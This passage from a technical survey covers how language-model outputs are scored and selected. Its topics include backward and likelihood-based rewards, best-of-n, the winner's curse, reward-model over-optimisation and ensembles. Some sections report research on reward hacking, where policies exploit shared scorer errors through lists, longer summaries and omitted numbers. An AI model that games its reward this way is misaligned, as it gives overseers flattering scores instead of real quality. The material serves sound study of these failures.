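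Backward scoring has the practical advantage of scoring the same string for every candidate. *Few-shot Reranking for Multi-hop QA via Language Model Prompting* (2022) used it to rank chains of documents that might together answer a question. The likelihood of the question given the chain worked much better than the likelihood of the chain given the question, partly because the scored text had the same length and wording for every chain.

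An ordinary language model can score backwards if the candidate comes first in the prompt. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) instead used models that run in the reverse direction to choose among *n* responses. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained such models on a larger scale, with up to 7 billion parameters and 435 billion tokens of text, to predict each token from the tokens after it. They combined the forward and backward scores as

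$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y) + \text{constant}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The backward score therefore acts as a penalty on responses that would be likely whatever the question was.

Using this score to select from 64 candidates generated by the maths model QwenMath gave a correct solution for 80.8% of 500 MATH problems. A random candidate was right 73.9% of the time, and a single answer generated by taking the most likely token at each step was right 78.0% of the time. On the AIME 2024 competition, selecting by the score solved 7 of 30 problems (23.3%), compared with 5 (16.7%) for the single answer. Yin and colleagues didn't compare the score with a majority vote or a trained outcome model, so the results don't show whether backward scoring works as well as either.

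They also offer a proof that the combined score penalises made-up reasoning. The proof assumes that the faulty solution is about as likely as the correct one in the forward direction and makes the question harder to reconstruct. The result depends mainly on the second assumption, which holds for some errors but not others. In the kennel problem, candidate C ignored the number of dogs of each breed, so "3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs" would be hard for a reverse model to recover from its working. If a solution were instead correct until it multiplied 21 by 7 and got 141, the question would be as easy to recover as from a correct solution.

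### Rewards that use a known answer

The probability of a reference answer given some reasoning is closer to the score needed for selection. If the generator writes reasoning *z* and then samples an answer, $p(a^* \mid x, z)$ is exactly the probability that this answer matches the reference answer $a^*$. But computing it requires $a^*$, and selecting among candidates is rarely useful when the right answer is already known. Researchers instead use this probability as a reward for training a generator on problems with known answers.

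The training uses reinforcement learning. After the generator writes each piece of reasoning, a program inserts the reference answer, and the model computes that answer's probability, which serves as the reward. This reward doesn't require a program to judge whether two differently worded answers agree, as a reward based on the correctness of sampled answers would.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of this reward on two 3-billion-parameter models. The comparison uses two sets of maths problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long answers, one of general instructions and one of written proofs. The simplest reward is the raw probability of the whole reference answer, as in an earlier method called VeriFree. The others are the logarithm of that probability and the average probability per token.

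The Llama model's results show the pattern. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

| Training | MATH solved, most likely tokens | MATH solved, random sampling | Perplexity on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 3.62 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | – |
| Raw probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 3.62 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.05 |
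| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 3.04 |
| Finetuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.04 |

On MATH, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model chose the most likely token at each step, but log-probability did noticeably worse with random sampling. On the proofs, raw probability did not work as a reward, while log-probability did as well as ordinary finetuning.

The raw probability failed as a reward on long answers because it was almost zero whatever the reasoning. For a 200-token proof, the untrained model's perplexity of 3.62 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-112}$. Reasoning that lowered the perplexity to 3.04 would be a great success, but it would raise the probability only to about $10^{-97}$, a difference far too small to affect training. The logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 35, which is easily large enough. Averaging the token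 probabilities also avoids the problem, because it doesn't multiply them.

However, log-probability held up on the proofs only because training nearly eliminated the reasoning, whose average length fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The method had become ordinary finetuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that when training began, the reference answer was already more likely after shorter reasoning, which probably started the decline in length. Penalties kept the reasoning long, but performance got worse. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts the reference proof, not whether it can write a valid one. The experiment therefore shows that log-probability still provides a usable training signal on long answers, but not that it teaches a model to reason about them.

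*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average token probability instead of the product. The paper illustrates this choice with a three-token answer whose first token could be replaced by a synonym. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so an easily guessed answer earns little reward and the reward reflects the improvement that comes from the reasoning.

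They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 77,000 questions from outside maths and tested it on seven sets of problems. It averaged 53.6%, slightly more than the 52.6% it reached when trained with a rule-based check of the answers. VeriFree averaged 49.4%. In a separate test, using the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average over its tokens cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. VeriFree reduces this problem by training only on reference answers of at most seven tokens, which excludes many questions.

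Log-likelihood rewards seem to beat right-or-wrong rewards mostly outside maths. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared the two by training models on the same data. With either reward, the models scored 31.5% on maths and science, but on general questions they scored 36.4% with log-likelihood and 34.6% with right-or-wrong rewards. This is probably because a program can easily check a number but often rejects a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer. When Yu and colleagues compared rewards with human judgements of correctness, the rule-based check had an AUROC of 0.95 on maths and 0.61 on general questions.

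Likelihood rewards can also show which steps of the reasoning helped. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the average log-probability of the reference answer after every step, and reward a step only if it raises this value above its previous high. If the value starts at −3.0 and then moves to −2.0, −2.5 and −1.8, the three steps earn 1.0, 0 and 0.2. The third step earns only 0.2 because its reward is measured from the previous high of −2.0, not from −2.5. If several wordings of the answer are acceptable, the method can use the most likely one, which reduces the problem of synonyms.

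Wang and colleagues warn that using such a reward to select candidates, with each candidate's own answer in place of the reference, would measure the model's agreement with itself. In the kennel problem, candidate C's working ends with 35 + 21, which makes 56 a very likely answer. Candidate C would get a high score because its answer follows from its working, even though the answer is wrong.

### Scoring the reasoning given the answer

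Korman used likelihoods in another way that doesn't require knowing the right answer. He trained an *inverse reasoning model*, which predicts the reasoning that connects a given question and answer. To score a candidate, he gave the model the question and the candidate's own answer, then took the average log-probability per token of the candidate's reasoning. The model estimates $p(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{question}, \text{answer})$, whereas the reverse models above predict the question.

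By Bayes' rule, for a question *x*, reasoning *z* and answer *a*,

$$p(z \mid x, a) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, z)}{p(a \mid x)}$$

None of these terms measures whether the answer is correct. The reasoning usually leads straight to the candidate's own answer, so $p(a \mid x, z)$ is close to 1 for good and bad candidates alike. This leaves the likelihood of the reasoning divided by how often the generator gives that answer, so even an exact estimate of this probability would be a poor guide to which candidate is right.

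The information about correctness comes from training. Korman first trained the inverse model only to predict the reasoning of correct solutions, but it tended not to use the answer. He then added a penalty that applies unless the average log-probability per token is at least 1 higher for correct solutions to a problem than for incorrect ones. Training therefore needs solutions labelled as correct or incorrect, as for an outcome model, but scoring a new candidate needs no reference answer.

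The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. Korman sampled 32 solutions to each problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, which left 3,483 from Countdown and 472 from GSM8K.

| Method of choosing | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
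| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown, the inverse model had a selection error of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority vote. When sampling stopped at the first solution above a set score, it reached 96.2% with an average of about four samples.

Countdown is a favourable test, though. Its answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which gives the inverse model much more information than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. A short program could also check the expression against the target without error. Just choosing the shortest reasoning cut the error to 13.1%.

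On GSM8K, the inverse model beat majority vote by about five problems, which is within the noise. It gained about 27 problems among the 141 where most samples were wrong, choosing correctly 38.3% of the time compared with 19.3% for the vote, but lost about 23 among the 331 where most samples were right, with 92.7% correct compared with 99.7%. Korman didn't compare the inverse model with a conventional outcome model trained on the same solutions, so it is unclear whether predicting the reasoning from the answer has any advantage over predicting success directly.

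## Choosing the best-scoring candidate, and what goes wrong

Best-of-n selects the candidate with the highest score, so a single large scoring error can decide the result. *Score-weighted voting* adds up the scores of candidates that share an answer, which is how 147 beat an overrated 56 in the kennel problem. If all the scores were equal, this would be an ordinary majority vote. It protects against one freak score but not against a mistake that many candidates share. Five solutions that answer 56 with scores of 0.3 each add up to 1.5, which beats a lone correct solution with 0.95. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, which research plans rarely do.

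*Pruning* uses scores earlier. A scorer reads unfinished sequences, and the generator stops working on the ones that seem likely to fail.

### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

Best-of-n changes which texts the user gets without changing the generator. Suppose everything the generator might write is ranked by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank *u* of a single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of *n* samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1 when *n* is large. With 100 candidates, the best one is in the top 1% of the generator's output 63% of the time.

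The usual measure of this shift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely best-of-n is than the generator to return a given text, and averages it over the texts that best-of-n returns:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.6 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. So a selected text is typically about 37 times as likely to come from best-of-100 as from a single attempt. Doubling *n* adds only about 0.7 nats.

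The formula is exact when no two samples tie and is an upper bound otherwise (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, 2024). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for generators with a limited number of possible outputs, where the exact value levels off as n grows. If a generator had ten equally likely solutions, best-of-100 would almost always return the top one, and the divergence could not exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

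The divergence from the generator doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. Choosing the candidate that comes first in alphabetical order would produce the same divergence as choosing with a perfect outcome model, so the divergence doesn't measure how much selection improves the output.

### Empty pools and wrong picks

Ramasubramanian (2026) points out in *The Tail and the Judge* that selection can fail in exactly two ways. Either the pool contains no correct candidate, or it contains one and the scorer picks a wrong candidate instead. Comparing *pass@k* with *best@k* separates these failures. *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* candidates is correct, which is also the success rate of a perfect scorer. *best@k* is the share for which the candidate chosen from the *k* is correct. The gap between 100% and pass@k is due to pools with no correct candidate, and the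 gap between pass@k and best@k is due to wrong picks by the scorer.

The generator's average success rate is a poor guide to pass@k. A generator that solves each problem in 40% of its attempts has a pass@4 of 87%. Another generator might also average 40%, but by solving half the problems in 80% of its attempts and never solving the other half. Its pass@4 is only about 50%, and more candidates would not raise it above 50%.

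*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports both measures for Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each question eight times. A single answer was right 55.6% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 78.8% of questions (pass@8). A second model, the verifier, then used the video to pick one of the answers. The best verifier was right 62.0% of the time. About 21% of questions had no right answer in the pool, and on roughly another 17% the verifier picked a wrong answer when a right one was available. Majority voting was right 58.9% of the time. With 16 answers per question, pass@k rose to 82.5% but majority voting stayed at 59.0%, so the extra candidates were useful only with a better selection method than voting.

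### Discarding candidates before they are finished

Pruning a fixed set of candidates can't raise pass@k, and sometimes lowers it by discarding the only correct one. Pruning can still be useful if it removes many more wrong candidates than correct ones, or if it saves enough computation to start new candidates.

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, without step labels. Besides the usual Bradley–Terry loss, they used a second loss on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. This loss makes the representation at one point in a correct solution similar to the representation at a later point in the same solution, and dissimilar to those in an incorrect one. The "goal" is the average representation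 at the end of the correct training solutions. A partly written solution's similarity to the goal, on a scale from −1 to 1, indicates whether it is heading towards a correct ending.

They took 50 solutions to each test problem, dropped those whose similarity fell below zero, and held a majority vote among the rest:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among all 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Vote after pruning | 86.0% | 59.6% |
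| Solutions dropped | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Correct share of the pool, before and after | 74.9%, 84.0% | 40.2%, 52.0% |

In one dropped solution, the similarity falls at the step that multiplies the price of a dozen donuts by 12. The token savings are hypothetical. The 50 solutions already existed, and Nath and colleagues calculated how many tokens stopping at the first negative value would have saved.

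On MATH, the averages also suggest that pruning removed more than half of the correct solutions, along with nearly three quarters of the wrong ones. About 20 of the original 50 solutions were correct (40.2%), compared with about 9 of the 17 that remained (52.0%). A majority vote can still succeed after such losses because the correct answer needs only a plurality. The losses would do much more harm to best-of-n on a hard problem, where perhaps one candidate in 50 is right.

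### A verifier that solves the problem itself

A verifier can get a high best@k without being good at choosing between candidates. If it takes the video as input, it could work out the answer without using the candidates and then pick whichever one matches. The candidates would then add nothing, and it would take less compute to prompt the verifier for the answer directly.

*Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by running each verifier twice, once with the candidates and once without. The difference in accuracy is the *Selection Increment*. On Video-Holmes, three of the verifiers did as follows:

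| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among 8 | Selection Increment | Compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest verifier gained the most from the candidates but still did worse than a vote, which needs no verifier. A large gain mostly means that the verifier is bad at answering alone. On TempCompass, another set of video questions, Muse Spark beat the vote by 7.9 points but scored another 1.1 points higher when it answered without the candidates. On VRBench, where the vote was right 91% of the time, both strong verifiers did worse than it.

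Even the gains over the vote are slightly overstated, because verifiers sometimes gave an answer that was not among the candidates, and the usual scoring counts such an answer as a success if it is correct. The largest gain on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant under stricter scoring, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The same question applies to generative verifiers. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, for example, worked out the correct total for the streaming problem on its own before rejecting the wrong one. Comparing the answers such a verifier selects with the answers it writes unaided would show how much the candidates add. A scalar outcome model can't write an answer, so it can only contribute by choosing among candidates.

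### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours candidates that are good and candidates that the scorer overrates, and the winner is usually both to some degree. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

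Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true quality behind a score *s*. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The variances of true quality and scoring error are equal here, so on average half of the winner's score, about 1.8, is true quality and the other half is error. A perfect scorer would have found a candidate with a quality of 2.5.

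| Candidates | Average winning score | Average true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more, but choosing the winner is still the right decision, and adding candidates still improves the quality of the one chosen. A more accurate scorer also helps. With 100 candidates, the winner's quality would be 2.2 if the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.1 if the standard deviation were 2.

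This is the *winner's curse*, and it can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version did best on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap fell to 1 to 5 points, because the errors came from having few test questions. A reward model's error on a given candidate is harder to remove, because scoring the same text again gives the same number.

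### Rare, very large errors

An extreme score is only weak evidence of high quality if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a candidate scores 10. If quality and errors are both normal, a quality of 5 plus an error of 5 has a relative likelihood of $e^{-25}$, while a quality of 0 plus an error of 10 has only $e^{-50}$, so the score is good evidence of high quality. With heavy-tailed errors, the more likely explanation is one huge error on an ordinary candidate.

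As a crude example of what this does to best-of-n, suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly for 99% of candidates but adds between 10 and 100 points to the scores of the other 1%, whatever their quality. If the pool contains any of these candidates, best-of-n selects one of them, whose quality is about 0 on average.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool has no overrated candidate | Average true quality of the winner |
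|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.02 |

This scorer would rank about 99% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would make it look excellent.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that, when quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of quality, the effect of increasing *n* depends on how heavy the errors' tails are. With normal errors, the selected candidate's quality keeps rising towards the limit as *n* grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the limit. With still heavier tails, it eventually falls back to that of a random candidate. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad candidates.

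It is less clear how often real reward models fail this way. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, using 32 candidates per prompt, and found few such failures, all in code generation. They also used four reward models to select from up to 256 answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. None showed a clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers to the MATH problems, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by 6 points at 256. These results are encouraging, but a pool of 32 would rarely include an error that affects one candidate in a thousand, and Cobbe and colleagues' outcome model started to decline only after about 400 candidates.

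Best-of-n limits how extreme the errors can get, because it can only choose from what the generator happens to write. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of score distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log *n*. Reinforcement learning lacks this limit because it can train the generator to produce overrated texts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores raises true quality without limit if the errors have light enough tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

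### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is selecting so hard on a score that true quality stops rising or falls while the score still rises. Researchers had often seen it by 2022, but measuring it properly would have taken an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then chose responses with a small model and checked the choices with the gold model.

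For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the gain over a single attempt, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it with *n* up to 60,000, where it still held.

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain is 1.18 at *n* = 100, peaks at 1.25 around *n* = 1,400, and falls to 1.16 at *n* = 60,000. In a case like this, going far past the peak wastes a lot of computation but reduces the gain only modestly.

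Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score declined less. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the two.

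Independent normal errors would only have slowed the rise, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to candidates unlike anything in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The models in this experiment are small by today's standards, and the gold model is itself a reward model with flaws that the experiment couldn't detect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and increased the number of training comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any *n* up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as their theory predicts. This growth is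 very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only a quarter. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

### Penalising unusual candidates

If unfamiliar candidates cause the decline, a scorer could mark them down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model and no new labels. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the generator. The predictor does this well for responses like those it trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The new score is

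$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y) \rVert^2$$

where *r* is the original score, *T* is the reward model's representation, *P* is the predictor's attempt to reproduce it, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Calculating the penalty costs about as much as calculating the original score.

They tested it on up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor had been trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. In each cell below, the first number is the highest accuracy at any *n* and the second is the accuracy at *n* = 512.

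| Score used | GSM8K | MATH | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper's headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative. In percentage points, the best result with the penalty is 3.3 higher than the reward model's best result and 11.1 higher than the reward model's result at 512 candidates.

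More surprisingly, the penalty alone (bottom row) nearly matches the combined score on GSM8K and beats it on the other two tests, even though it contains no information about which answers are right. The reward model was evidently bad at scoring answers to these problems, since only 1.7% of those it selected on BigBench-Hard were right. The method might add much less to an outcome model trained on maths.

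Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt specifies a format for the final number. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that didn't use this format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. Familiar responses tend to follow the format, so the penalty favours them whether or not it detects bad reasoning.

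Yu, Wu and Block also prove that the penalty beats plain best-of-n by a margin that grows at least like $\sqrt{\log n}$, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that true quality is a linear function of a few features of the response, that the reward model is exactly right about those features and wrong only about others, and that the responses follow a normal distribution. They present this setup as a simplified illustration, not a realistic model of language.

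A correct but unusual solution also loses points. This probably matters little in school maths, where most correct solutions look alike, but it could matter a lot when someone is searching hundreds of research plans for an exceptional one. Conservative ensemble scores also penalise uncertainty, by marking a candidate down when several reward models give it different scores, but they require training more than one reward model.

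## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble gives every candidate several scores, but best-of-n needs a single number to rank by. If *k* reward models give a candidate the scores $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, there are four common ways to combine them:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ |
| Median | The middle score, once the scores are in order |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ |
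| Variance penalty | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ |

The number $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement among the models lowers a candidate's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) got its best results for best-of-n with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Suppose three reward models score a sound answer and two flawed ones:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty |
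|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Flawed, overrated by all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

If only the first two answers are in the pool, the mean selects the flawed one because its score of 3.0 outweighs its two low scores. The other three rules select the sound answer. When the third answer is added, it ranks first under every rule. The models give it similar scores, so the variance penalty subtracts almost nothing.

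Conservative rules can also reject good answers. An excellent answer with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 0.5 would lose to the sound answer under the minimum rule, because one model scores it too low. It would win under the other three rules.

The effect of the variance penalty on the ranking depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores were ten times smaller, the means would shrink tenfold but the penalties a hundredfold. The answer that one model overrates would then score higher than the sound one again, at 0.112 to 0.100. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses that version.

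### Why the scores need a common zero

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the scores that a reward model trained on pairs gives to every response to a prompt would not change its loss. The size of this shift can vary between prompts and between models.

The shift doesn't affect rankings by the mean, because it moves all candidates for a problem by the same amount, but it can make the other rules pick the wrong answer. Suppose the first model's scores in the example were 5 lower for this problem. The sound answer would have scores of −4.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the flawed answer, which the first model overrates, would have −2.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The first model's score is now always the minimum, so the minimum rule ranks candidates by the one model that is wrong, and the flawed answer wins with −2.0 against −4.0. It also wins under the variance penalty,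 with −1.1 against −3.4. The median still picks the sound answer after this shift. But if the second model's scores were 5 higher and the third's 5 lower, the first model's score would always be the median, and the flawed answer would win under that rule too.

Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small term to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Scores of 7 and 5 have the same Bradley–Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1, but the new term adds 1.44 to the loss for the first pair and nothing for the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, calls this step crucial and often overlooked, because different zero points can look like disagreement. Outcome models trained on individual labels don't need it, because their scores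 are probabilities.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose every member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the standard formula for the variance of the averaged error:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

An ensemble of *k* members is therefore worth $k / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent ones:

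| Members | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.25$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of reward models is worth more than two independent ones.

In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, best-of-100 gave an average true quality of 1.8 with one scorer and 2.5 with a perfect one. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise the 1.8 to 2.3. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would reach 2.0, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would hardly change.

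Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal the errors they share. An answer with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 might have a true quality of 2, with tiny errors in the scores, or a true quality of 0.5 that every model overrates by about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can identify an error common to all of them. Identifying such an error requires outside evidence, such as a unit test or a person's judgement.

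One panel of four reward models was estimated to be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because the errors were measured against another learned scorer, and any noise in that scorer looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

### Finetuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Coste and colleagues added ensembles to Gao and colleagues' experiment, which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they made 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then trained five reward models on the same labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main test. These models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the training data.

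With *n* = 12,500, selecting with an ensemble gave a gold score up to about 30% higher than selecting with the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, and it declined under the mean only with noisy labels. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

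These percentages are for the largest *n*, where a single model can over-optimise the most. Part of the gain comes from the ensemble avoiding the resulting decline, so someone choosing among 50 candidates should probably expect a smaller gain.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters how the members of an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then finetuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

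The 25 models had similar accuracy on data like their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Reward models share more of their errors when they come from the same pretraining run. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.2 points higher than a single sample. The gain was 2.0 points when other models from the same pretraining run did the scoring, and 1.7 points when models from different runs did. Checking the gain with models from the same run would therefore reveal only about half as much exaggeration as checking it with models from different runs.

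Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also selected better responses. The table gives the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary response from the generator. Each ensemble has five members of 3 billion parameters.

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different finetuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
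| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same annotations as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge. The ensembles still beat single models on both tasks, but the advantage of different pretraining seeds was statistically significant only for summaries.

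Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared some errors, which reinforcement learning exposed. After training against an ensemble, the assistant wrote about half of its replies as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. On a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

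### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

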